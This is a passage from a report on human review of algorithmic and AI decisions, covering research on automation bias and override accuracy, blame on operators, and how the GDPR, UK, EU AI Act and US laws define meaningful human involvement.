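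Green's evidence that overrides usually make things worse is less conclusive. He cites studies in which US judges often detained defendants an algorithm had recommended releasing, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The racial difference is troubling, but nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, so the number of overrides doesn't show how many were mistakes. Green also notes a counterexample, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

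Most of his evidence concerns scores and predictions and predates the wide adoption of LLMs by businesses. The later analyses in section 4 found that people can improve on AI at tasks they do better than it does. Sterz and colleagues accept that the results are mixed and caution against dismissing oversight before defining what would make it effective. So the evidence doesn't justify concluding that people can't oversee algorithms, but a firm can't assume its own reviewers will succeed.

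That is enough to support Green's main proposal, which he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify the algorithm's use in writing and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then have to approve the plan. A private insurer has no electorate to consult, but it could require the same evidence before launch. The people who want to use the system would bear the burden of proof, rather than the customers it harms.

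### Blame for the nearest person

Oversight can also determine who takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the failure takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

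The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is one of her examples. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much. The control room had no direct indicator of that water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Plant managers had also failed to fix a recurring problem with a clogged pipe. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

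In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 received even more confusing evidence. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The crash killed all 228 people on board. Many American reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

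Elish acknowledges that these operators made mistakes, but argues that the reporting gave too little weight to the people who had designed and maintained the equipment. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that no dose had been delivered. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the software, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are most at risk of being blamed immediately after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated properly.

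A claims handler could end up in the same position. The insurer chooses the model, sets her target and decides which documents she sees, but her name is on the refusal. She is morally responsible, under the definition Sterz and colleagues use, only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and her signature doesn't prove that she had any of them. Responsibility can also be shared. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, after which the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators could have checked more carefully, but the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

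A reviewer without a real choice may not feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system involved in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those with a choice. An employer that adds a powerless reviewer so that someone will feel accountable may therefore not succeed.

Elish's cases show how misplaced blame can arise but not how often it does. She also studied public perceptions, mostly in America, and did not address legal liability.

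### Reasons for review besides accuracy

Some defenders of human review would keep it even if it corrected few errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles for a person besides correcting mistakes and bias. The person may act as a backstop when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or be accountable for the result.

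Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, is probably the strongest of these reasons for an insurer's customers. A refused customer may know facts that were missing from the file, and she needs someone who can consider them and change the outcome. Green accepts that treating individuals fairly requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context. But he objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to use it.

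One argument for human review is that institutions owe it to people as a matter of dignity. A review in the online law journal Jotwell argues that courts owe litigants a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what a prison term or the loss of benefits would mean to them. It also cites the principle that whoever hears a case must decide it. A customer who explains her situation to an employee who can't change a refusal hasn't had such a hearing. The employee's presence may even mislead her, since *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that people are more likely to trust an AI system when told that a human is involved.

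*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets two conditions for responsibility, which a name on a form does not meet by itself. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. In the book's example, a ration shop in India denied someone food under Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme. The system did not respond to the country's constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the denial.

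These arguments answer Green only in part. They show that a low catch rate isn't always a reason to remove people, but each purpose still requires a reviewer with information, time and authority. If checking every output raises wrong decisions from 100 to 169, someone who defends the checks for the sake of dignity still has to explain why that is worth 69 more wrong decisions.

Often the insurer can avoid this choice by using people differently. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the whole system of human and machine instead of just adding a person to it. For example, the insurer could offer every refused customer a hearing instead of having a handler approve every letter. Suppose 1,000 customers appeal and 30% of their refusals were wrong. A reviewer with the same catch rate of 30% and false override rate of 1% would correct 90 wrong refusals and overturn seven correct ones. She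 would probably do better, because a customer who appeals can bring evidence the model never had, such as testimony from the plumber who saw the hose. Hearings wouldn't help customers who don't appeal, or the insurer when the model pays a claim it should have refused.

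## What does the law count as human involvement?

Some laws on automated decisions apply only when no person is meaningfully involved, which gives firms a reason to add a reviewer, even one who never changes a decision. Other laws require oversight of certain systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. Both kinds describe what reviewers must know and be allowed to do, but none of the laws covered here requires proof that reviewers catch errors.

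### The incentive to add a reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", as quoted in ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*. The right applies only to decisions that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.

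A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that the firm must provide safeguards even then. If the decision is based on contract or consent, these include a chance to contest it with a human.

If the insurer's model refuses claims by itself, the insurer needs one of the three exceptions and has to provide the safeguards. If a handler approves each refusal, and that approval counts as human involvement, Article 22 no longer applies. The customer loses the specific right to have someone reconsider the refusal, even if the handler never opened the file.

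A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive can be. If notices and appeals cost an average of £3 per decision and a click costs 20p, a company making 100,000 decisions a year saves £280,000 by using the click. If a regulator has a 2% chance each year of discovering that the clicks involve no real review, discovery would have to cost the company more than £14 million for the safeguards to be cheaper.

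Regulators have long said that clicking to approve a recommendation is not enough to count as human involvement. In 2019 the ICO summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Under that guidance, reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation instead of routinely applying it, and must have the authority and competence to reject it. But an approval log looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the file, so a regulator has to investigate what the reviewer did.

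A reviewer can also meet these criteria and still miss most errors. Participants in section 4's hiring experiment had the résumés and could ignore the AI, so a regulator could reasonably count them as involved, yet they closely followed its biased advice.

Many decisions that fall outside Article 22 still carry duties of human review and transparency under other rules, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from LOTI, a London public-sector technology body.

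### When a score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice closed one loophole in Article 22 with its December 2023 ruling in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights. SCHUFA argued that it supplied only information and that the bank made the decision.

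The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

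The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores job applicants, if employers reject nearly everyone with a low score. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", and agreement between scores and decisions isn't enough to show how much staff rely on the scores. If a bank rejects 95% of applicants with low scores, its staff may be following the scores or finding good reasons of their own in the files.

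The bank could test this by giving staff a random sample of the same files without the scores. If they rejected only 60% of those applicants, the score would be raising rejections by 35 points. The test would show how much the score influences staff, but not whether their decisions are right with or without it.

### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated the accounts of some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority also found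 that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The fine is almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to Mills & Reeve.

Uber disputes part of the account. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 European drivers for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many drivers the automated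 decisions affected.

According to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore shows that removing people altogether can be expensive, but not how a regulator would treat a handler who approves everything.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had been involved, but the court found that the company had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic.

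### The UK's new rules

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that the law moved from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

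| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22A | Defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it |
| 22B | Restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data |
| 22C | Requires the firm to inform people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention |
| 22D | Lets a minister specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement |

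A British firm still avoids these duties if a human is meaningfully involved in the decision. But it gains less from this than an EU firm would, because it may now rely on its legitimate interests to automate many decisions, as long as it provides the safeguards. For decisions based on ordinary data, human involvement therefore frees the firm from the safeguards rather than from a ban. The incentive to add a nominal reviewer remains stronger for decisions based on health data, because a firm may automate those only under narrower conditions, such as explicit consent.

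The ICO's inquiry into recruitment, discussed in section 6, explicitly gives employers a choice between applying the safeguards and meaningfully involving a person in the decision about every candidate. An employer that claims to involve people but has managers rubber-stamp the scores has neither involved them meaningfully nor applied the safeguards.

### What the British regulator expects

The draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) describes five things the human reviewer should do or have:

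- She reviews the decision at a point where her review can affect the outcome.
- She is able to influence the outcome.
- She has the discretion and authority to change the decision.
- She has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- She takes into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The firm should apply these criteria to every decision and record how the person took part. Reviewing a decision after it takes effect doesn't count as involvement in making it, and neither does designing the system or entering data for it to process.

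The rules apply only to significant decisions, but the ICO interprets "significant" broadly. Its list of relevant effects includes the denial of insurance, so an automated refusal of a household claim would probably qualify. If similar decisions matter greatly to some people and little to others, a firm should give everyone the safeguards unless it can reliably tell the two groups apart.

The ICO says occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. This follows from the wording of the law, but a firm that tries to look at every decision may catch fewer errors. In section 5, a handler who divided her day among 500 drafts caught 23% of the errors. If she instead fully checked only 50 drafts that the system flagged, she would catch 48%, using the rates in section 1's flagging example. The other 450 decisions would then be solely automated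 and would need the safeguards.

The insurer might do better to choose this arrangement and actually provide the safeguards. Customers could challenge decisions the reviewer never saw, and she would have time to investigate the ones most likely to be wrong. A firm determined to keep every decision outside the rules would give up that advantage.

The criteria also leave out some evidence a reviewer needs. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO regards this as meaningful involvement. But if the clock is wrong, the manager could consider all the data behind the decision and still repeat the error. To catch it, she would need other evidence, such as the employee's account or a colleague's.

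Britain has separate rules for decisions by the police and other law-enforcement bodies. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the relevant part of the Data Protection Act as amended, requires anyone assessing whether a reconsideration was meaningful to consider how far its conclusion came from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A reviewer who only recalculates the same score could fail to catch a mistake in the original decision.

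The guidance is not final. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and *Technology*, the ICO's list of planned guidance, schedules the final version for "Winter 2026". *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. The final text will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, so the criteria may change.

The ICO has begun to describe risk-based controls for AI agents, and it asked for evidence on agents in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO currently expects organisations to choose deliberately how much autonomy an agent has and to set approval thresholds that fit the risk. The ICO describes human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging practice. An insurer might therefore let an agent collect documents by itself but require human approval before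 the agent refuses a claim.

### Required oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act takes the second approach and requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used to select job applicants, judge people's creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The household insurer's claims model is not on the list, so the GDPR would apply to it but these duties would not.

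Article 14 mainly covers how the provider designs the system. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 14(1) | The provider designs the system so that people can effectively oversee it during use |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse |
| 14(3) | Oversight measures match the system's risk, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or specifies what the deployer must do |
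| 14(4)(a) | The overseer can understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for anomalies |
| 14(4)(b) | She can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias |
| 14(4)(c) | She can interpret the output correctly |
| 14(4)(d) | She can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output |
| 14(4)(e) | She can intervene or stop the system safely |
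| 14(5) | Before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control |
| 26(1) | The deployer follows the instructions for use |
| 26(2) | It assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 26(3) | It remains free to organise its own staff and resources for oversight |
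| 26(4) | It makes sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| 26(5) | It monitors the system, reports risks and serious incidents, and suspends use when it sees a risk |
| 26(6) | It keeps the system's logs for at least six months |
| 26(7) | An employer tells workers and their representatives before using the system at work |
| 26(8)–(10) | Further duties cover registration by public bodies, data protection assessments and police use of biometric identification |
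| 26(11) | The deployer tells people when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them |
| 26(12) | It cooperates with the authorities |

An employer can't avoid these duties by having a manager approve the model's rankings. Article 26(11), for example, explicitly covers systems that only assist with decisions. The Act exempts some listed systems that do minor preparatory work or don't materially influence decisions, but it doesn't exempt systems that profile people, as most tools that score job applicants do.

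The clause on automation bias requires the provider to make it possible for the overseer to remain aware of her tendency to over-rely on the system, but the provider doesn't have to show that this awareness improves her decisions. It may not, since training did not protect the doctors in section 4 from flawed advice.

Article 26 addresses the reviewer's working conditions more directly. The "support" it requires could include enough time and access to original documents, but the article doesn't specify either. A recruiter with a certificate and an override button might satisfy a narrow reading even with only one minute to review each applicant.

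The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The GDPR's rules on automated decisions remain in force.

### The United States

California's privacy regulations use a threshold like Article 22, but define it more precisely. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who:

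- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision,
- reviews the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The second requirement would help with the faulty clock, because the manager would have to consider relevant information besides the clocking-in data. If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the business avoids the specific duties on notice, access and opting out. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

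The regulations also exempt a business from providing an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. For some hiring decisions, it can instead qualify for an exception by using a tool that works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The hiring exception doesn't require anyone to measure how well a reviewer corrects the tool.

California's governor vetoed a 2025 bill, SB 7, that would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied primarily on the system, a human reviewer would have had to gather and consider other relevant information, so the bill would also have covered cases where a person makes the final decision but mostly follows the software. Legislators returned to the subject in 2026.

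New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, covers tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, an employer is covered only if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Covered employers must commission an annual bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates, but the law sets no standard for a human reviewer.

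An employer that believes its recruiters give the score less weight can decide that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Because employers make this decision themselves, an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a violation, so these counts don't give a rate of noncompliance. They do show how little the public can learn from this law.

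The city's enforcement has not filled that gap. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, is broader. It covers systems that are a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions such as hiring, lending and insurance, so a reviewer's approval would not by itself exempt a system. After an adverse decision, a person could appeal and receive human review if technically feasible. In 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 while they considered further changes, so businesses should check whether the 2024 text still applies.

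Anti-discrimination law doesn't depend on whether a person was involved. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed claims that Workday acted as the employers' agent to proceed, because he alleged that its software recommended some applicants and rejected others. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which helped make it plausible that the rejection was automated.

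In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. But an employer or vendor facing such a claim would gain little by showing that someone clicked "reject", because the click does not remove any adverse impact the screening has on a group, as judged by tests such as the four-fifths rule in section 3.

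### Which reviewer conditions each law requires

The table shows whether the main laws and their guidance explicitly require each of the five things a reviewer needs (see section 7) and a proven catch rate.

| | Evidence beyond the model's output | Competence | Enough time | Authority | A reason to object | Proven catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and guidance | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
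| UK Article 22A and draft guidance | Partly: the data behind the decision | Yes | No: only review before the decision takes effect | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | Yes | No: only "support" | Yes | No | No |
| California privacy regulations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Colorado's law as passed in 2024 | Partly: on appeal, a person can correct wrong data | No | No | No | No | No |

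Authority and competence are the easiest conditions to document in a job description or training record, and most of these laws require both. Time and motivation depend on workloads and targets, which the laws leave to employers. A handler could therefore meet every explicit requirement in the UK's draft guidance while an unrealistic daily target discourages her from changing anything.

Several of these laws require measurements of the software. The AI Act requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, and New York's audits compare how a tool treats different groups. Neither measurement shows how often a reviewer corrects the tool's errors or changes its correct outputs to wrong ones.

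The AI Act's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system might give a regulator grounds to ask what share of errors reviewers catch, but the Act doesn't define "effectively" or set a minimum rate. Firms can still measure the rate themselves. An insurer accused of rubber-stamping could defend itself much better by showing that its claims handlers found 40 of 50 known errors under their normal workload than by producing only a log of their approvals.

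## Do changes to training and to the screen help reviewers?

Some changes help, but the results are uneven. Making people record their own judgement before they saw the model's answer helped trainee teachers resist bad advice, but it didn't help doctors classify heart sounds. Explanations have helped some experts and misled many members of the public. In one of the more promising trials, doctors saw a coloured signal based on other models' ratings of the advice. Few of these experiments report how much time the change adds.

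### More suspicion or better judgement

A new screen or a training course can raise the catch rate by helping a reviewer tell wrong drafts from correct ones, or by making her more suspicious of every draft, which also raises the false override rate. Suppose the claims handler from section 5, whose impressions of correct and wrong drafts are two standard deviations apart, reviews 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong.

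| | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong letters after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 32% | 0.7% | 40 |
| A warning makes her more suspicious | 84% | 16% | 159 |
| Better evidence moves her impressions three standard deviations apart | 70% | 0.7% | 21 |

If an experiment tested her only on wrong drafts, the warning would rank first, even though it almost quadruples the number of wrong letters. A fair test has to include correct drafts too.

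### Judging before the model's answer appears

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept a model's answer. The insurer could hide the draft letter until the handler has recorded whether she would pay the claim. Comparing the draft with her own decision should make her less likely to anchor on the draft. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

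*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers set the advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing. Half the participants saw the advice before they heard each recording. The others listened and answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers.

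All the advice in the last block was wrong, so the share of correct answers there is also the catch rate. It was 52% for people who judged first and 65% for those who saw the advice first. With only two possible answers, people would have caught 50% by guessing.

The researchers had expected the opposite. Judging first may not have done any harm, since the 95% confidence interval for the 12.5-point gap is about −2 to 27 points, based on a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. But the interval also suggests that any benefit in the last block was small.

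Those who judged first often had the right answer and changed it after seeing the advice. Their accuracy before they saw the advice did not fall significantly over the four blocks, and in the last three it was higher than participants' accuracy with the advice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the system, since their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 said without being asked that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

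Participants also overruled good advice. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time but people using it were right only 81%, so they must have rejected its correct answer in at least 9% of cases.

The experiment simulated an extreme malfunction. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so the bad advice may not be the only cause of the results in that block. Participants knew little about the patients, whereas a doctor in a clinic could look for other symptoms.

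Trainee teachers did better when they made their own judgment before seeing AI advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 160 of them at a Chinese university to judge 12 classroom scenarios either before or after seeing the advice. For each scenario, they chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. In one, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the assumption that the quiet student was not engaged.

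When the advice was misleading, those who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). When the advice was correct, they had 0.82 times the odds, but this difference could be due to chance (0.60 to 1.13).

Even a small loss of accuracy when the advice is correct could matter in a business, because most business output is not misleading, whereas half of Yan's advice was. Suppose people who see the advice first get 50% of cases right when it is misleading and 80% when it is correct. Based on Yan's two odds ratios, judging first would change these figures to about 66% and 77%. It would then improve overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the advice were misleading. If the true loss is zero, judging first would help at any error rate, but Yan's experiment was too small to establish that there is no loss.

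In a larger study of skin diagnosis, whether people saw the AI's prediction before or after their first answer made no significant difference to final accuracy, either for the public or for doctors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, and asked 153 primary care doctors to name a range of skin conditions. Everyone answered twice. Some answered alone and then with the AI's prediction, while others saw the prediction first and answered again after it disappeared.

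The order did seem to affect how much people deferred to the AI. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images the AI also got right. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential people by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, though this could be chance, and by 19 points among doctors who saw an LLM's explanation. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu describes this pattern as a form of automation bias.

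However, this measure is weak evidence of whether the doctors deferred to the AI. Each doctor saw only two or three cases with wrong predictions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so a doctor who ignored the AI would still get both of two cases wrong 78% of the time. Many doctors would therefore count as deferential even if the AI had not influenced them.

Schlicker and colleagues note that judging first takes longer, but they give no timings. If it added two minutes to the 9.6 minutes a handler spends on each claim, the handler could review 41 claims in eight hours instead of 50. An insurer might still accept the slower pace to preserve handlers' skills, since they would keep practising the decision even if they caught no more errors.

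### Explanations

An explanation is most likely to help a reviewer catch errors when checking it takes less work than redoing the task. If the reason given in a letter for refusing a claim is that a numbered clause excludes gradual leaks, the handler can read that clause in seconds. If the reason is that the stains in the photographs look old, she has to study the photographs herself to check it, and she may instead accept it because it sounds plausible.

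The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

In the skin study, explanations increased the AI's influence on members of the public, whether the AI was right or wrong. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when people saw the AI's prediction in each format.

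| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the areas behind the prediction | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM explanations still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right on ten of every twelve images. Compared with the prediction and score alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong, so they would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than about 42% of the time. An explanation can therefore improve average results while making people worse at catching errors. That may suit someone who uses an accurate model for advice, but not a reviewer whose job is to catch the model's errors.

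The primary care doctors did not show this pattern, and wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, which lets doctors compare an explanation with what they already know. Another possible reason is that the doctors were so rarely right that they had little accuracy to lose. Medical students deferred more than the doctors on the same task, which supports the expertise explanation, though the researchers used the same weak measure of deference. LLM explanations improved the doctors' accuracy by 17.7 points and the plain prediction improved it by 25.8, but the difference could be due to chance.

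Explanations helped more in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans and short descriptions. Some radiologists worked alone. Others received output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Those who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

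A radiologist can compare each step of the argument with the scan, which fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier. But the step-by-step advice was also right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis, so part of the gain may come from better advice. The step-by-step version also takes about three times as long to read, averaging 189 words compared with 63. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and for the length of the advice and answers, the gap between the groups shrank to about 2.5 points.

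Two studies of an AI that explained its melanoma predictions in terms dermatologists use had different results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that the explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, and that the gain did not depend on their experience. Firms that judge a new screen by asking reviewers whether they like it could be misled, because explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy, as in the 2023 study.

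### Confidence scores and source links

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so about 80% of the outputs marked "80% sure" should be correct. To be useful to a reviewer, the score also has to separate good drafts from bad ones. A model that is right 95% of the time could print "95%" on every letter and be perfectly calibrated, but the handler would still not know which letters to check.

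An insurer that marks drafts red or green can test the colours by having an expert check a sample of each. The colours help handlers decide which drafts to check closely if, for example, 30% of red drafts and 2% of green ones are wrong, but not if 5% of both are wrong.

The way a screen presents a result can mislead reviewers. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* discusses software that estimates how much of an essay an AI wrote. A figure such as "AI content: 87%" looks precise even to teachers who know the software makes mistakes, and it may anchor their judgement before they have read the essay closely.

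*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a signal that varied from case to case. Seventy-two doctors, all trained in using AI, assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three LLMs of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

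The trial's abstract gives one score for all six cases, so it doesn't show how the cues affected responses to wrong and correct advice separately. If the cues made no difference when the advice was correct, the gain on the three cases with errors would be about 15 points. If they also made doctors doubt correct advice, the gain on those three would have to be larger. The difference would matter to a business whose model is usually right. The doctors also received the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

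The cues probably did more than remind doctors to be careful, because the ratings gave them new information about each recommendation. But the ratings came from three other models, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes (see section 3), so a shared mistake could get a green rating. The three models may also spot errors that researchers planted more easily than errors an LLM makes by itself. An insurer would need to test the colours on its own model's natural errors before relying on them.

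Source links help when they open the passage that supports a statement and the reviewer reads it. In the court study described in section 7, reviewers with an AI assistant that supplied citations were more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time, though the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the citations. But the Air Canada chatbot in section 6 linked to a page that contradicted its answer, and the customer still relied on the answer. A text with many links can look well supported even if nobody opens them.

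The insurer could find out whether its links help by recording how often handlers open them and having an expert check whether the linked passages support the letter.

### Warnings and training

A general warning that the AI can be wrong takes almost no time to give. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which 616 participants classified images of tissue samples as showing a disease or not. Most worked with an AI for 60 images and then without it for another 25. The warning reduced the bias people picked up from the AI. This matters for reviewers who also decide some cases alone, because they might otherwise repeat the model's mistakes. But a general warning can't identify which outputs are wrong, so it may only make people more suspicious.

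General training has a mixed record. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course, but flawed advice still misled them. Taking the implicit association test described in section 4 changed which candidates people preferred, but the study did not show that they followed the AI less.

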